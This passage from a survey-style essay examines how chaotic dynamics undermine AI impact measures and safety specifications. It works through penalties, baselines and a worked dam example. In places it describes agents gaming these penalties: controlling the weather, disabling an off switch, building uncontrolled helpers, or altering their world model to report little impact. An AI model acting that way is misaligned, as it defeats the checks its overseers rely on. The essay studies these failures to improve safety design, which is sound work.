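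They could do this only because they already knew what the weather had done. When they put the adjusted starting states into Pangu, the error fell by 21% at most, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast rather than describing the real atmosphere better. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the improvement was similar. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, which narrowed the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10%. This method may help forecasters estimate the true state of the atmosphere. But responsibility depends on what an agent can know before it acts, and nobody has yet found such starting states in advance.

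Ordinary forecasts can still improve. Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, notes that errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters in practice. According to earlier work that Selz and Craig cite, the butterfly effect would become the main obstacle once those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Storms may therefore become foreseeable days earlier than they are now, but the robot would need months of foresight.

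### Poison with unknown victims

Limiting responsibility to foreseeable harm may seem to excuse too much, because releasing a poison is unacceptable even if nobody knows who will be hurt. Not knowing the victims' names is also no excuse in Nye's case of killer robots that pick their victims from a list of everyone in the world. A poison in the air also involves chaos, so it is a good test of whether a probability shift distinguishes the two kinds of ignorance.

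Suppose someone releases a poisonous cloud. The wind will carry it to one of a hundred towns, and which one depends on details of the air that nobody can measure. Each town has 10,000 inhabitants, and the poison will kill a hundred people wherever it arrives. Each inhabitant has a 1 in 100 chance that the cloud will come and, if it does, a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it, so the release raises each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Over a million inhabitants, that adds up to a hundred deaths.

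If the same person releases the poison a minute later, it may drift to another town and kill a hundred other people. The choice of minute is like the robot's choice of street, since it changes who dies without making anyone's death more likely. But the decision to release the poison at all makes a hundred deaths practically certain, and we can calculate this without knowing who will die or in which town.

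The poison is still in the air and still harmful after mixing has destroyed the information about where and when it entered. Similarly, the ink in Park's glass turns the water grey, even though nobody can tell from the colour where the drop went in.

As with the tiny risks of single robot trips, we have to add up the increases before deciding whether they are small enough to ignore. Under Cardozo's test, it is enough that the injured person belongs to a group the conduct foreseeably endangered, such as everyone who lives downwind, even if no particular victim was identifiable in advance.

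### Choosing not to know

Even if probabilities depend on what the agent knew, it can't lower its average expected harm just by knowing less. Suppose the robot has to empty unlabelled barrels into a river. It knows that one in a hundred contains a poison that would kill a hundred people, and that a test takes a minute, but it skips the test. If a barrel turns out to be poisonous, the robot's owner can truthfully say that the robot didn't know. But given what it did know, emptying the barrel added 0.01 × 100 = 1 expected death. Skipping the test replaces a large expected harm for a few barrels with a small one for every barrel, and the average stays the same.

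If the test is reliable, a policy of testing each barrel and emptying only the safe ones adds no deaths. Choosing to skip the test and empty every barrel adds one expected death per barrel. So when we evaluate policies, deliberate ignorance counts as a harm like any other.

This calculation fails if the agent has arranged never to learn that barrels can contain poison, because its own estimate of the risk is then zero. We therefore have to include what the agent could have found out with reasonable effort, as courts do when they ask what a reasonable person *should* have known. How much effort is reasonable depends on what is at stake, and it is reasonable to expect a one-minute test if it saves one life on average.

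Some courts go further and treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The robot with the barrels would not meet this standard, because 1% is not a high probability. Its owner would instead be liable for carelessness, which requires no proof that anyone knew about the poison.

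Ignorance is a better excuse for the storm than for the barrel. Emptying an untested barrel is more dangerous than leaving it alone. But even if forecasts could reveal which routes lead to a storm, a robot that chose its route without checking them would leave the chance of a storm at 1%, the same as if it had made no trip. The robot would miss an opportunity to prevent a storm, which may be wrong if checking is easy, but it would be failing to rescue people rather than harming them.

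### Whether a better forecaster is more responsible

People who can foresee and prevent more harm may have to do more, even about dangers they did not create. In a 1966 Privy Council case from Western Australia, lightning set fire to a tall tree on a farm. Workers cut the tree down, and the landowner left it to burn out. The wind changed and carried the fire to a neighbour's land. The court held the landowner liable and said that an occupier's duty depends on what one can reasonably expect of that person in their circumstances. Someone who knows about a fire and can easily put it out has a stronger duty than someone who lacks the strength or the money.

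For weather, this means that two robots could take the same route before the same storm but bear different responsibility for it. If one chose blindly and the other knew what the route would lead to and had a safe alternative, only the second robot's action made the storm more likely, given what it knew. The difference comes from how each robot used its knowledge. A robot that has excellent forecasts but never uses them to choose a route has the same effect on storms as one with no forecasts.

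Foresight does not limit the responsibility of a perfect forecaster, however. Suppose the robot could see exactly who would die in storms during the year after each of its 1,024 routes. If ten million people each face a risk of one in a million, ten die on average. If people died independently of one another, the route with the fewest deaths would have about 1.6 on average. By taking that route, the robot would save eight or nine lives compared with choosing without foresight. But it would also know which one or two people would die, who would almost certainly have lived had it taken another route.

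If we calculate the harm after the robot has seen the forecast, each victim's risk has risen from one in a million to certainty. A system that multiplies harm by ten, as in the earlier examples with λ = 10, would subtract a penalty of 16 lives from a gain of 8.4. It would score better by its own standard if it deliberately avoided the forecast, even though more people would die.

Calculating the harm of the policy, before the robot sees the forecast, removes this incentive. If the policy is to check the forecast and take the safest route, everyone's risk of dying in a storm falls from one in a million to about one in six million. Nobody's risk rises, so there is no harm to penalize. A policy of using forecasts to move storms from a rich coast to a poor one would still count as harmful, because it raises the risk for everyone on the poor coast.

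A victim's family could object that the robot knew she would die and took the route anyway. Kamm's ambulance, which runs over pedestrians in order to save more patients, also lowers everyone's risk in advance, and buying it still seems wrong. Unruh replied that the ambulance adds a new kind of danger. The robot's policy doesn't, because people faced the same storms before and now face fewer deadly ones. Some people will still feel that knowingly sending a storm towards one person is worse than letting storms head towards ten by chance. But to act on that feeling, the robot would have to ignore a forecast that could save most of the ten.

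## Impact measures for AI systems in a chaotic world

All the calculations of harm so far require someone to decide which outcomes are bad and for whom. For a capable AI system, nobody may be able to list every bad outcome. A system whose only goal is to cure a patient's cancer could reach it by destroying every cell in the patient's body. An engineer who thought to forbid killing would still have to think of imprisonment and everything else that could go wrong. Researchers proposed impact measures, which penalize any large change to the world, to avoid the need for such a list.

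Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave such a system the objective

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R measures how much it changes the world, and μ sets how heavily R counts. They put an upper limit on u, so that the system can't make up for an enormous R by doing the task on an enormous scale. Their baseline is a world in which nobody succeeds in switching the system on. To give this world a definite probability, they imagine that the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for the gas blocking it.

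In *Low-impact agency*, their review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) divide the problem into choosing a baseline, choosing what to measure, and predicting effects with a world model. They treat chaos as a difficulty for the world model and conclude that the system should consider only its predictable impact. But chaos also affects which baselines and measures can work.

### Why a simple penalty stops working

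Suppose R is the average distance between where each air molecule ends up and where it would have been under the baseline. This measure seems sensible over a few seconds, since a robot rolling down a street moves far less air than a bomb does. But after a few years, winds have mixed the air of the whole globe, and a molecule's position in one history is practically unrelated to its position in the other. Two random points on the Earth's surface are on average a quarter of its circumference apart, or about 10,000 kilometres. So R is about 10,000 kilometres whether the robot takes the other street or deliberately sets off a hurricane.

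When R is the same for every available action, subtracting the penalty μR doesn't change which action scores highest, so the system behaves as if it had no penalty. Counting how many things an action affects fails in the same way, because every action has some slight physical influence on nearly everything.

Tests might not reveal this failure. A weak system with a crude world model predicts that most of its actions will have few effects, so the penalty can distinguish between actions. If the system later learns enough physics to predict that every action will rearrange the atmosphere, the penalty stops restraining it, perhaps just as it becomes able to do serious damage.

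The penalty can also create an incentive to control the weather. Suppose a system plans ahead for a hundred tasks, and R is calculated afresh for each one, with doing nothing during that task as the baseline. Each task incurs the maximum penalty, say 1, because it disturbs the weather. During the first task, the system could build machinery that holds the weather to a fixed course. Building it adds no penalty, because the penalty for that task is already at its maximum. The later tasks then no longer disturb the weather, so the total penalty falls from 100 to about 1. If a system with perfect forecasts knew that its action had prevented a hurricane, it might also bring the world closer to the baseline by destroying the towns that the hurricane would have destroyed.

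### Comparing probabilities of coarse descriptions

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrated the problem with an election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits. The election is so close that his vote makes Alice win. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many other minor events could have swung such a close election. The AI should therefore consider only the changes that someone could predict beforehand from knowing that the AI was on.

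Their main proposal is coarse-graining. The designers choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities have the same values, up to some rounding. If V is the full list of values, the penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

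where the maximum runs over all possible lists. Nobody has to measure the quantities, because the system only has to estimate the probabilities. The designers must leave out anything too closely tied to the system, such as its own electricity use, but they could include the electricity use of the whole country.

The result depends on whether the system averages over possible histories before or after comparing them. If it calculates the probability of a cyclone with and without its action, then subtracts, it gets practically zero. If it estimates how often the two histories will differ, it gets 2p(1 − p) for a cyclone of probability p, whatever it does. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula subtracts probabilities, so variables the system can't predict will have little effect on R. Because the formula uses the system's own probabilities, the earlier cautions about poison with unknown victims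 and about agents that steer chaos also apply.

The formula has another weakness, unrelated to chaos. Suppose 1,000 independent yes-or-no variables each have a 50% chance of "yes", and the AI raises each chance to 60%. Anyone who counted the yeses could tell with more than 99% confidence whether the AI had done this. But even the most likely combination of values has a probability of only 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²²², so R is practically zero. The penalty becomes noticeable only if the AI makes one exact combination likely.

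Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work. One could add up the changes calculated separately for each variable, which in this example gives 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. That sum would not reflect changes in how the variables are correlated, such as floods that become no more frequent but always strike every city at once.

Choosing the variables also involves value judgments. In a case that Naiff and Goel discuss, an AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. To avoid this result, designers have to choose variables that people care about, even though impact measures were meant to avoid specifying human values.

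### Why exact descriptions cannot work

There is a mathematical reason why any measure of this kind needs a coarse description. A standard way to compare two probability distributions P and Q is their total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|,

where the sum runs over all exact states w of the world. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no state is possible under both.

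Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, so that each exact state has exactly one successor and one predecessor. As time passes, the probability of each state moves to its successor. The sum then has the same terms in a different order, so the distance never changes. At the start, the signal has got through in every state that is possible under X and in none that is possible under ¬X. The distance is therefore 1, and it remains 1 whether the AI conquers the planet or does nothing.

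A coarse description groups states into cells and compares only the total probability in each cell, so differences within a cell can cancel. The baker's map, a chaotic system that repeatedly stretches, cuts and stacks a square, shows how. In this example, the left half of the square represents Mill Street and the right half represents Canal Street. After one step, the Mill Street points fill the bottom half and the Canal Street points fill the top half. After eleven steps, the two sets form alternating layers, each 1/2048 as high as the square. They still have no points in common, so the total variation distance between them remains 1. But if we record only whether a point is in the top or bottom half, the distance falls to zero at the second step and stays there.

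A finer description only delays this. Someone who divided the square into 2,048 equal layers could still tell the streets apart after eleven steps, but not after twelve.

### Measuring information and traces instead

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how much difference it makes to know that the AI is on. If the AI is harmless, this knowledge should hardly change the expected value of anything people care about. The penalty is

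R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|,

where u′ can be any of a large set of utility functions and S any set of other facts about the world.

Taking the maximum over sets of facts makes the measure sensitive to small disturbances again. Suppose S includes the facts that the other votes are tied and that the last voter will choose Alice after apricots and Bob after biscuits. Given these facts, anyone who knows whether the AI made breakfast can work out who wins the election, so the breakfast has an enormous impact. The measure can work only if the designers keep such detailed facts out of S.

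Another of their ideas is that an undetectable action has little impact. If no record remains of someone who lived in London in the nineteenth century, that person probably changed little. To make this precise, they imagine an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which starts from background information b and considers an event g some fifty years later. The penalty is the AI's own estimate of

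R = E′ |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|.

Here the system averages *after* subtracting. If b is detailed enough for the ideal predictor to forecast the weather exactly, both probabilities are 0 or 1. The AI can't make that forecast, but it can calculate how often they will differ. For a storm of probability p, the average size of the difference is again 2p(1 − p), whatever the AI does.

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that such a predictor might always be able to detect the AI, so they imagine revealing the future to it in random pieces until it finds one hypothesis ten times as likely as the other. The fewer pieces it needs, the greater the AI's impact. (As printed, their formula sets R equal to the fraction of the future that the predictor needs, which would reward an AI for leaving obvious traces, so the formula has to be reversed.) But a predictor that could follow the weather exactly would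 need only a few weather reports, so this measure, too, works only with coarse background information. A lack of traces also doesn't show that an action was harmless, since murder harms its victim even if everyone forgets the victim.

### Using a low-impact system

Even with a good R, someone has to choose μ. One could start with a very large value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might then go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

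Several AI systems that each have a low impact can have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using this to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical aim, and each acts as if the other were switched off. The laser would miss without the other coordinate, so each AI expects its answer to change almost nothing. The same reasoning could hide joint damage, much as each company in a crowded oil market could claim that others would have replaced its sales.

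### A test with chaotic dynamics

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test for side effects in surroundings that can change chaotically. The test uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. An AI agent moves around the grid and can add or remove cells. It earns three points for each living cell it adds in a marked area and one for each unwanted red cell it removes. Disturbing green patterns doesn't change its score, and the test measures the damage to them as the side effect.

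Some boards also contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, so such a board could have reached many different states without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore let each board keep running after the agent had finished and sampled 1,000 of its states. They did the same for a run in which the agent had done nothing. They then calculated how often each square held each type of cell.

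They then compared the two maps using the earth-mover distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one heap of earth into another. In their version, moving a cell one square adds about 0.2 to the distance, moving it five squares adds about 0.76, and creating or destroying one adds 1. Two runs of a constantly changing region have nearly the same map, even though their boards never match. With 1,000 samples, chance alone produces a distance of roughly 10% of the average number of random cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

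The method assumes that one long run passes through typical states in their usual proportions. This assumption is reasonable on a small board, but the real world has trends, such as a warming climate, that make an ensemble of separate runs safer.

Wainwright and Eckersley used the distance only for scoring. During training, some agents had no penalty, and others lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state. The agents without a penalty learned their tasks within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, but further training made them more efficient without making them safer. On boards without spawners, a moderate penalty reduced the damage, though safety remained poor, and a large penalty made the agents do nothing.

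On boards with spawners, the penalty made agents disturb the random patterns *more*, through the same incentive that could lead an agent to control the weather. Agents removed newly grown cells to bring the board closer to its starting state, and would destroy the spawners rather than let them produce anything.

### Preserving what the agent can still do

Instead of asking how different the world is, one can ask which options an action has closed off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how easily an agent can get from state x to state y as

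reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the journey takes, γ is a number slightly below 1, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If s is the present state and s′ the baseline state, the penalty is

(1 / number of states) × Σ max{0, reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y)},

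where the sum runs over every state y. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, because no return is possible in either case.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized this to *attainable utility preservation*. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ is doing nothing, the agent maximizes

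R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R(s, a) is now the ordinary reward for the task. The idea is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably also affects the goals people really have. In small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch leaves the agent better able to pursue every auxiliary goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so.

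Both groups found that the choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own:

| Baseline | What the agent compares | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world now and at the beginning | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world now and as it would be if the agent had never acted | Rescuing a vase for a reward, then putting it back where it will break |
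| Stepwise inaction | The result of the latest action and of doing nothing at that step | Leaving a door open after going out, so that the wind breaks a vase |

In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided the first two kinds of behaviour when combined with the stepwise inaction baseline. That baseline can still be a poor guide to safety. For example, an agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so the baseline would not penalize it for spilling coffee in the car.

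Comparing only the next moment would also miss delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, looking one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for an action whose penalty should be about 250. Both groups therefore use *inaction rollouts*, in which the agent simulates taking its action and then doing nothing for some time, simulates doing nothing from the start, and compares the results.

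### What happens when the rollouts diverge

These experiments took place in worlds without sensitive dependence. In a chaotic world, the result depends on how finely the designers describe the states. Nobody could bring about one exact arrangement of the air molecules from any starting point, so the reachability of almost every exact state is practically zero with or without the action. Relative reachability would then give almost no penalty even for breaking a hundred vases. Wainwright and Eckersley note a related difficulty for random environments, where nearly every state the agent visits is unique. If the states are coarse, such as "the vase is intact", relative reachability can work.

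Rollouts cause a different problem. Suppose one auxiliary goal requires a bridge, and storms destroy the bridge in 1% of simulated years whatever the robot does. If the robot compares a single pair of year-long rollouts, the bridge survives in only one of them about 2% of the time, so the average penalty for any action is about 2% of that goal's value. If the robot averages many rollouts for each alternative before subtracting, the penalty shrinks towards zero, but slowly, because the absolute value turns chance differences in either direction into a penalty. With 100 rollouts on each side, the false penalty is still about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.1%.

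Attainable utility preservation does not always need rollouts. Qᵢ is an expected value, so if the agent learns it from experience or from a coarse model, it averages over storms that the agent can't foresee. Shorter rollouts also avoid the divergence, but they miss slow harms. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead. A robot that looked nine days ahead would miss most of the changes its actions make to later storms, but it would also miss the harm from a poison that takes a month to act.

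In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for remaining able to do possible later tasks. To keep the agent from interfering with others, they count a task only if a reference agent that had followed the baseline could also complete it. They proved that in a deterministic world, no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline. In their gridworlds, the exact version of the method avoided both side effects and interference.

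Even in a deterministic world, chaos can bring back the incentive to control the weather. Suppose that storms make a later task impossible in 10% of histories, and that it doesn't matter how long the task takes. If the agent follows the baseline, its history is the same as the reference agent's, so both can do the task 90% of the time. If it does anything else, the weather in the two histories becomes independent, and both can do the task only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. An agent that has to act to do its present job could raise this to 90% by suppressing storms, because it could then do the task whenever the reference agent could. This doesn't contradict the proof, since 90% is still the maximum.

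Averaging can also hide the agent's own effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. An agent that compares only averages could stop the person every time and break the vase itself 10% of the time without changing the average. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore prefer to compare histories with the same random seed, the number from which a simulation generates its chance events, but they are unsure how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

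A fixed random seed would not keep the storms the same either, because the action changes the weather. A better comparison would hold fixed whatever the action does not affect, such as whether the person is about to come in, and average over whatever it changes unpredictably.

### Whether impact is something that happens to agents

Discussing *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner says that we feel an impact when we change our beliefs about how well we can get what we want. He concludes that impact is not mainly about the state of the world. If every air molecule on Earth were moved but everyone could still do everything they could before, it would be strange to say that anything important had happened. Nobody would lose anything, either, if the stars that no one can ever reach were rearranged.

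On this view, the robot's turn into Mill Street has no impact, but the cyclone's arrival months later has an enormous impact on the woman who drowns.

One commenter found the theory close to a tautology. Turner agreed that it is one, but replied that almost all earlier work had discussed impact as disruption of the environment. Another commenter described a taxi driver who doesn't care where a passenger wants to go. The passenger's answer determines the driver's whole afternoon, but does not make it better or worse. Turner replied that the driver has learned something without being affected in the relevant sense. Turner's reply seems right for a safety measure, since changing plans does no harm if the new plan is as good as the old one.

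In a harder case, we learn that something has vaporized a distant planet whose inhabitants' joys and sufferings exactly balanced, by our own moral standards. We could never have influenced the planet, so our prospects have not changed, yet the news seems momentous. Turner said it would not feel momentous to him. A better answer is to consider the prospects of the inhabitants, some of whom were enjoying their lives and have lost everything.

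By that standard, attainable utility preservation measures the wrong agent's prospects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that it tracks what the AI can achieve rather than what the people it affects can achieve. The same action often reduces both, since a broken vase, for example, is of no use to anyone. But a robot that kills a stranger may remain just as able to reach its auxiliary goals.

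Naiff and Goel describe another loophole, in which an AI penalized for becoming more powerful builds a second machine that it does not control or persuades a person to act for it. The penalty covers only the AI's own abilities, so it may miss most of what the helper can do. A measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, does not have this gap. Naiff and Goel also warn that an AI could lower its penalty by changing its world model until the model predicts little impact, and they found little research on preventing this.

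### What has followed these measures

Some researchers doubted early on that impact measures would solve the main problems of AI safety. According to *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Oliver Habryka, explaining a grant for Turner's work, thought concrete progress on those problems "very unlikely", although other researchers whose judgement he trusted were enthusiastic. In describing the approach, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites examples from 2017 to 2020.

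Recent work mostly adapts parts of the older measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse, judged by values the agent estimates by imagining various situations. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) extend attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the strength of the penalty as failures occur. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a rate of harm relative to a reference action, much like Richens and colleagues' penalty. It would have the same problem with storms if it treated the two histories as independent.

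A more modest approach is to penalize particular steps that a program can check. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents on system administration and customer service tasks with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents rewarded only for results broke such rules in nearly every episode. With a penalty for each violation, they broke almost none and still did the tasks. On another benchmark, which the model could rarely solve, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. Chaos can't affect such a penalty, which depends on what the agent does and not on what happens months later. But someone has to write a list of rules, which impact measures were originally meant to make unnecessary.

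*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead limits how far an agent's behaviour can depart from what would be best for an agent with no information about its particular goal. It proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe, but that a strong enough limit lets the agent do better than it would with no information. Because the limit applies to the choice of policy, a butterfly effect in the outcomes cannot use it up. For the same reason, the limit does not distinguish a small change in behaviour that only rearranges storms from an equally small change that releases a poison.

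## Writing a safety specification around attributable effects

A safety specification starts from a list of bad outcomes, unlike an impact measure. In a chaotic world, it is easy to write a specification that no system can meet.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems around such specifications. Their designs combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a mathematical proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. They argue that testing alone can't give this assurance, because testers may miss a serious fault. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

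They suggest starting from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition of harm. The robot strictly harmed the drowned woman by that definition, so a specification that forbade all such harm would also forbid the robot's trips.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme to develop the necessary tools. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In late 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the required abilities would probably soon appear in other models. The agency also dropped a planned call for more projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is now spending £22 million on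 eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

The programme's current plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), includes specifications based on attributable effects, such as a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Ammann, who now directs the programme, lists water systems among possible later applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

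### Two specifications that no system can meet

The simplest safety specification for an AI system that controls a dam's gates would be that no action may lead to a death. A verifier would have to reject every action after which a death is possible. In some possible histories, a later storm kills somebody whether the gates open or stay shut, so the verifier would reject every option, including doing nothing. The engineers could avoid this by leaving the weather out of the world model, but then the model could not predict the floods that the dam is there to prevent.

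A limit on probability seems more realistic. Suppose the probability of a death in the town below the dam must stay under 1 in 1,000 for the next 30 days. If the town has 10,000 inhabitants and 1% of them die in an average year, about eight die every 30 days. The chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 3,700, so the system breaks the limit whatever it does.

Counting only drownings may not be enough. If the chance of a fatal flood is already 1 in 500, that risk alone exceeds the limit. Releasing water to cut the chance to 1 in 600 would also fail, so the system would have to refuse an action that makes the town safer. The same problem can affect the guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a separate AI model that estimates how likely an action is to lead to harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above some threshold. If the estimate includes harm that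 would have happened anyway, the guardrail may reject every action.

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of harm if a system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer, then compares the two to remove the background risk. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by a set amount or more.

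For rare harms, this is close to limiting the ratio of the two probabilities. If the limit is 0.1, a risk of 1 in a million may rise to about 1.1 in a million, while a risk of 50% may rise to 52.5%. A limit on the probability shift allows the same number of extra deaths at any level of background risk, which seems fairer to people who are already in danger.

### A specification for a dam

The dam and the numbers in this example are imaginary. Forecasters expect heavy rain in two days. The AI system has to decide whether to release water beforehand to make room in the reservoir.

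The engineers first choose the outcome, which here is drowning in the river or the reservoir. They can leave out cyclones on other continents, because the release leaves their probability practically unchanged. A full specification would add other outcomes, such as a loss of drinking water.

Next, they divide the people at risk into three groups: 10,000 in the town, 500 living beside the reservoir, and 50 camping or fishing on the riverbank. A release that protects the town could sweep away the campers, and an average over all 10,550 people would hide that harm.

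The baseline is the operators' existing rule, which is to keep the gates shut until the water reaches a certain height and then open them gradually. Doing nothing would be a poor baseline because a dam whose gates never open can overflow and collapse. In their comparison, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but they say that an agent needs another safe default when inaction is risky.

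The engineers set the time horizon at 30 days, which is long enough for the rain to arrive and the released water to drain away. Finally, they decide that no decision may raise anyone's risk of drowning in that time by more than 2 in a million. For every group, the system must satisfy

p₁ − p₀ + m ≤ 2 in a million,

where p₁ is a group member's risk if the system takes the action, p₀ is the risk under the existing rule, and m is a margin for errors in the world model. Both probabilities take into account everything the system knows, including its rain forecasts.

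Because the release hardly changes how *probable* any pattern of rain is, the engineers can estimate both by simulating each alternative with the same rainfall, which reduces random noise. Drownings would be too rare in the simulations to estimate the smallest risks by counting them, so the engineers would have to calculate those risks from their parts, such as how fast the river rises and how many campers leave in time.

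Suppose they arrive at these risks of drowning, per million people in each group:

| Group | Existing rule | Slow release, with a siren | Fast release at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town (10,000) | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Reservoir shore (500) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Riverbank (50) | 10 | 10.5 | 400 |

The slow release lowers the risk for the town and the reservoir shore but raises it on the riverbank by 0.5 in a million, which is within the limit if the margin is no more than 1.5. The fast release raises the riverbank risk by 390 in a million, so it fails.

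The fast release would still save lives overall. Expected deaths are about 0.20 under the existing rule, 0.08 with the slow release and 0.09 with the fast one. If the slow release were impossible, a system that minimized total deaths would choose the fast one and accept the danger to the campers. The specification forbids that choice, so it acts as a constraint against harming. Unlike the constraint that Nye criticized, it allows most actions, because it ignores deaths that the system redistributes by changing the weather.

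The verdicts depend on the baseline. Suppose the town's risk would be 300 in a million if the gates stayed shut. Against that baseline, a badly delayed release that left the risk at 100 in a million would look like a great improvement, although it is five times as dangerous as the existing rule. If the baseline were the slow release, the existing rule would fail, because it leaves the town's risk 12 in a million higher. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set its risk limits by collective deliberation, and the people below the dam would have good reason to ask for a say in the baseline too.

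### How large the margin for error should be

Suppose, based on past floods, that the model's risk estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the same error affects both alternatives, the true shift on the riverbank could be as large as 1.5 in a million. The margin is then 1, and the slow release still passes.

But the errors may not be the same. The model may be right about the existing rule, which operators have followed for decades, and wrong about releases before a storm, which nobody has tried. If it underestimates only the risk of the slow release by a factor of three, the true risk on the riverbank is 31.5 in a million and the shift is 21.5, which would make the action unsafe. So the margin has to depend on how well the engineers have tested the model for that kind of action.

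Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to account for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ after n steps. With hourly steps, 30 days is 720 steps. Even if ε is 1 in a million, the policy could violate the specification with probability up to about 720 in a million, far above the dam's limit of 2 in a million. Meeting the limit this way would require an ε of at most about 1 in 360 million. This calculation is too pessimistic for the dam, since most errors in a river model would not lead to a drowning, but it shows how hard it is to guarantee very small risks over many steps.

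The margin could be smaller if engineers could measure a model's errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which systems learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, the error from leaving out detail. For the dam, the measurement would have to cover extreme floods, which have the least data.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the model is wrong. If the river rises faster than predicted, a backup controller should take over, because switching the system off would be dangerous at a dam. The existing rule could serve as the backup.

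### Automated cars and blame

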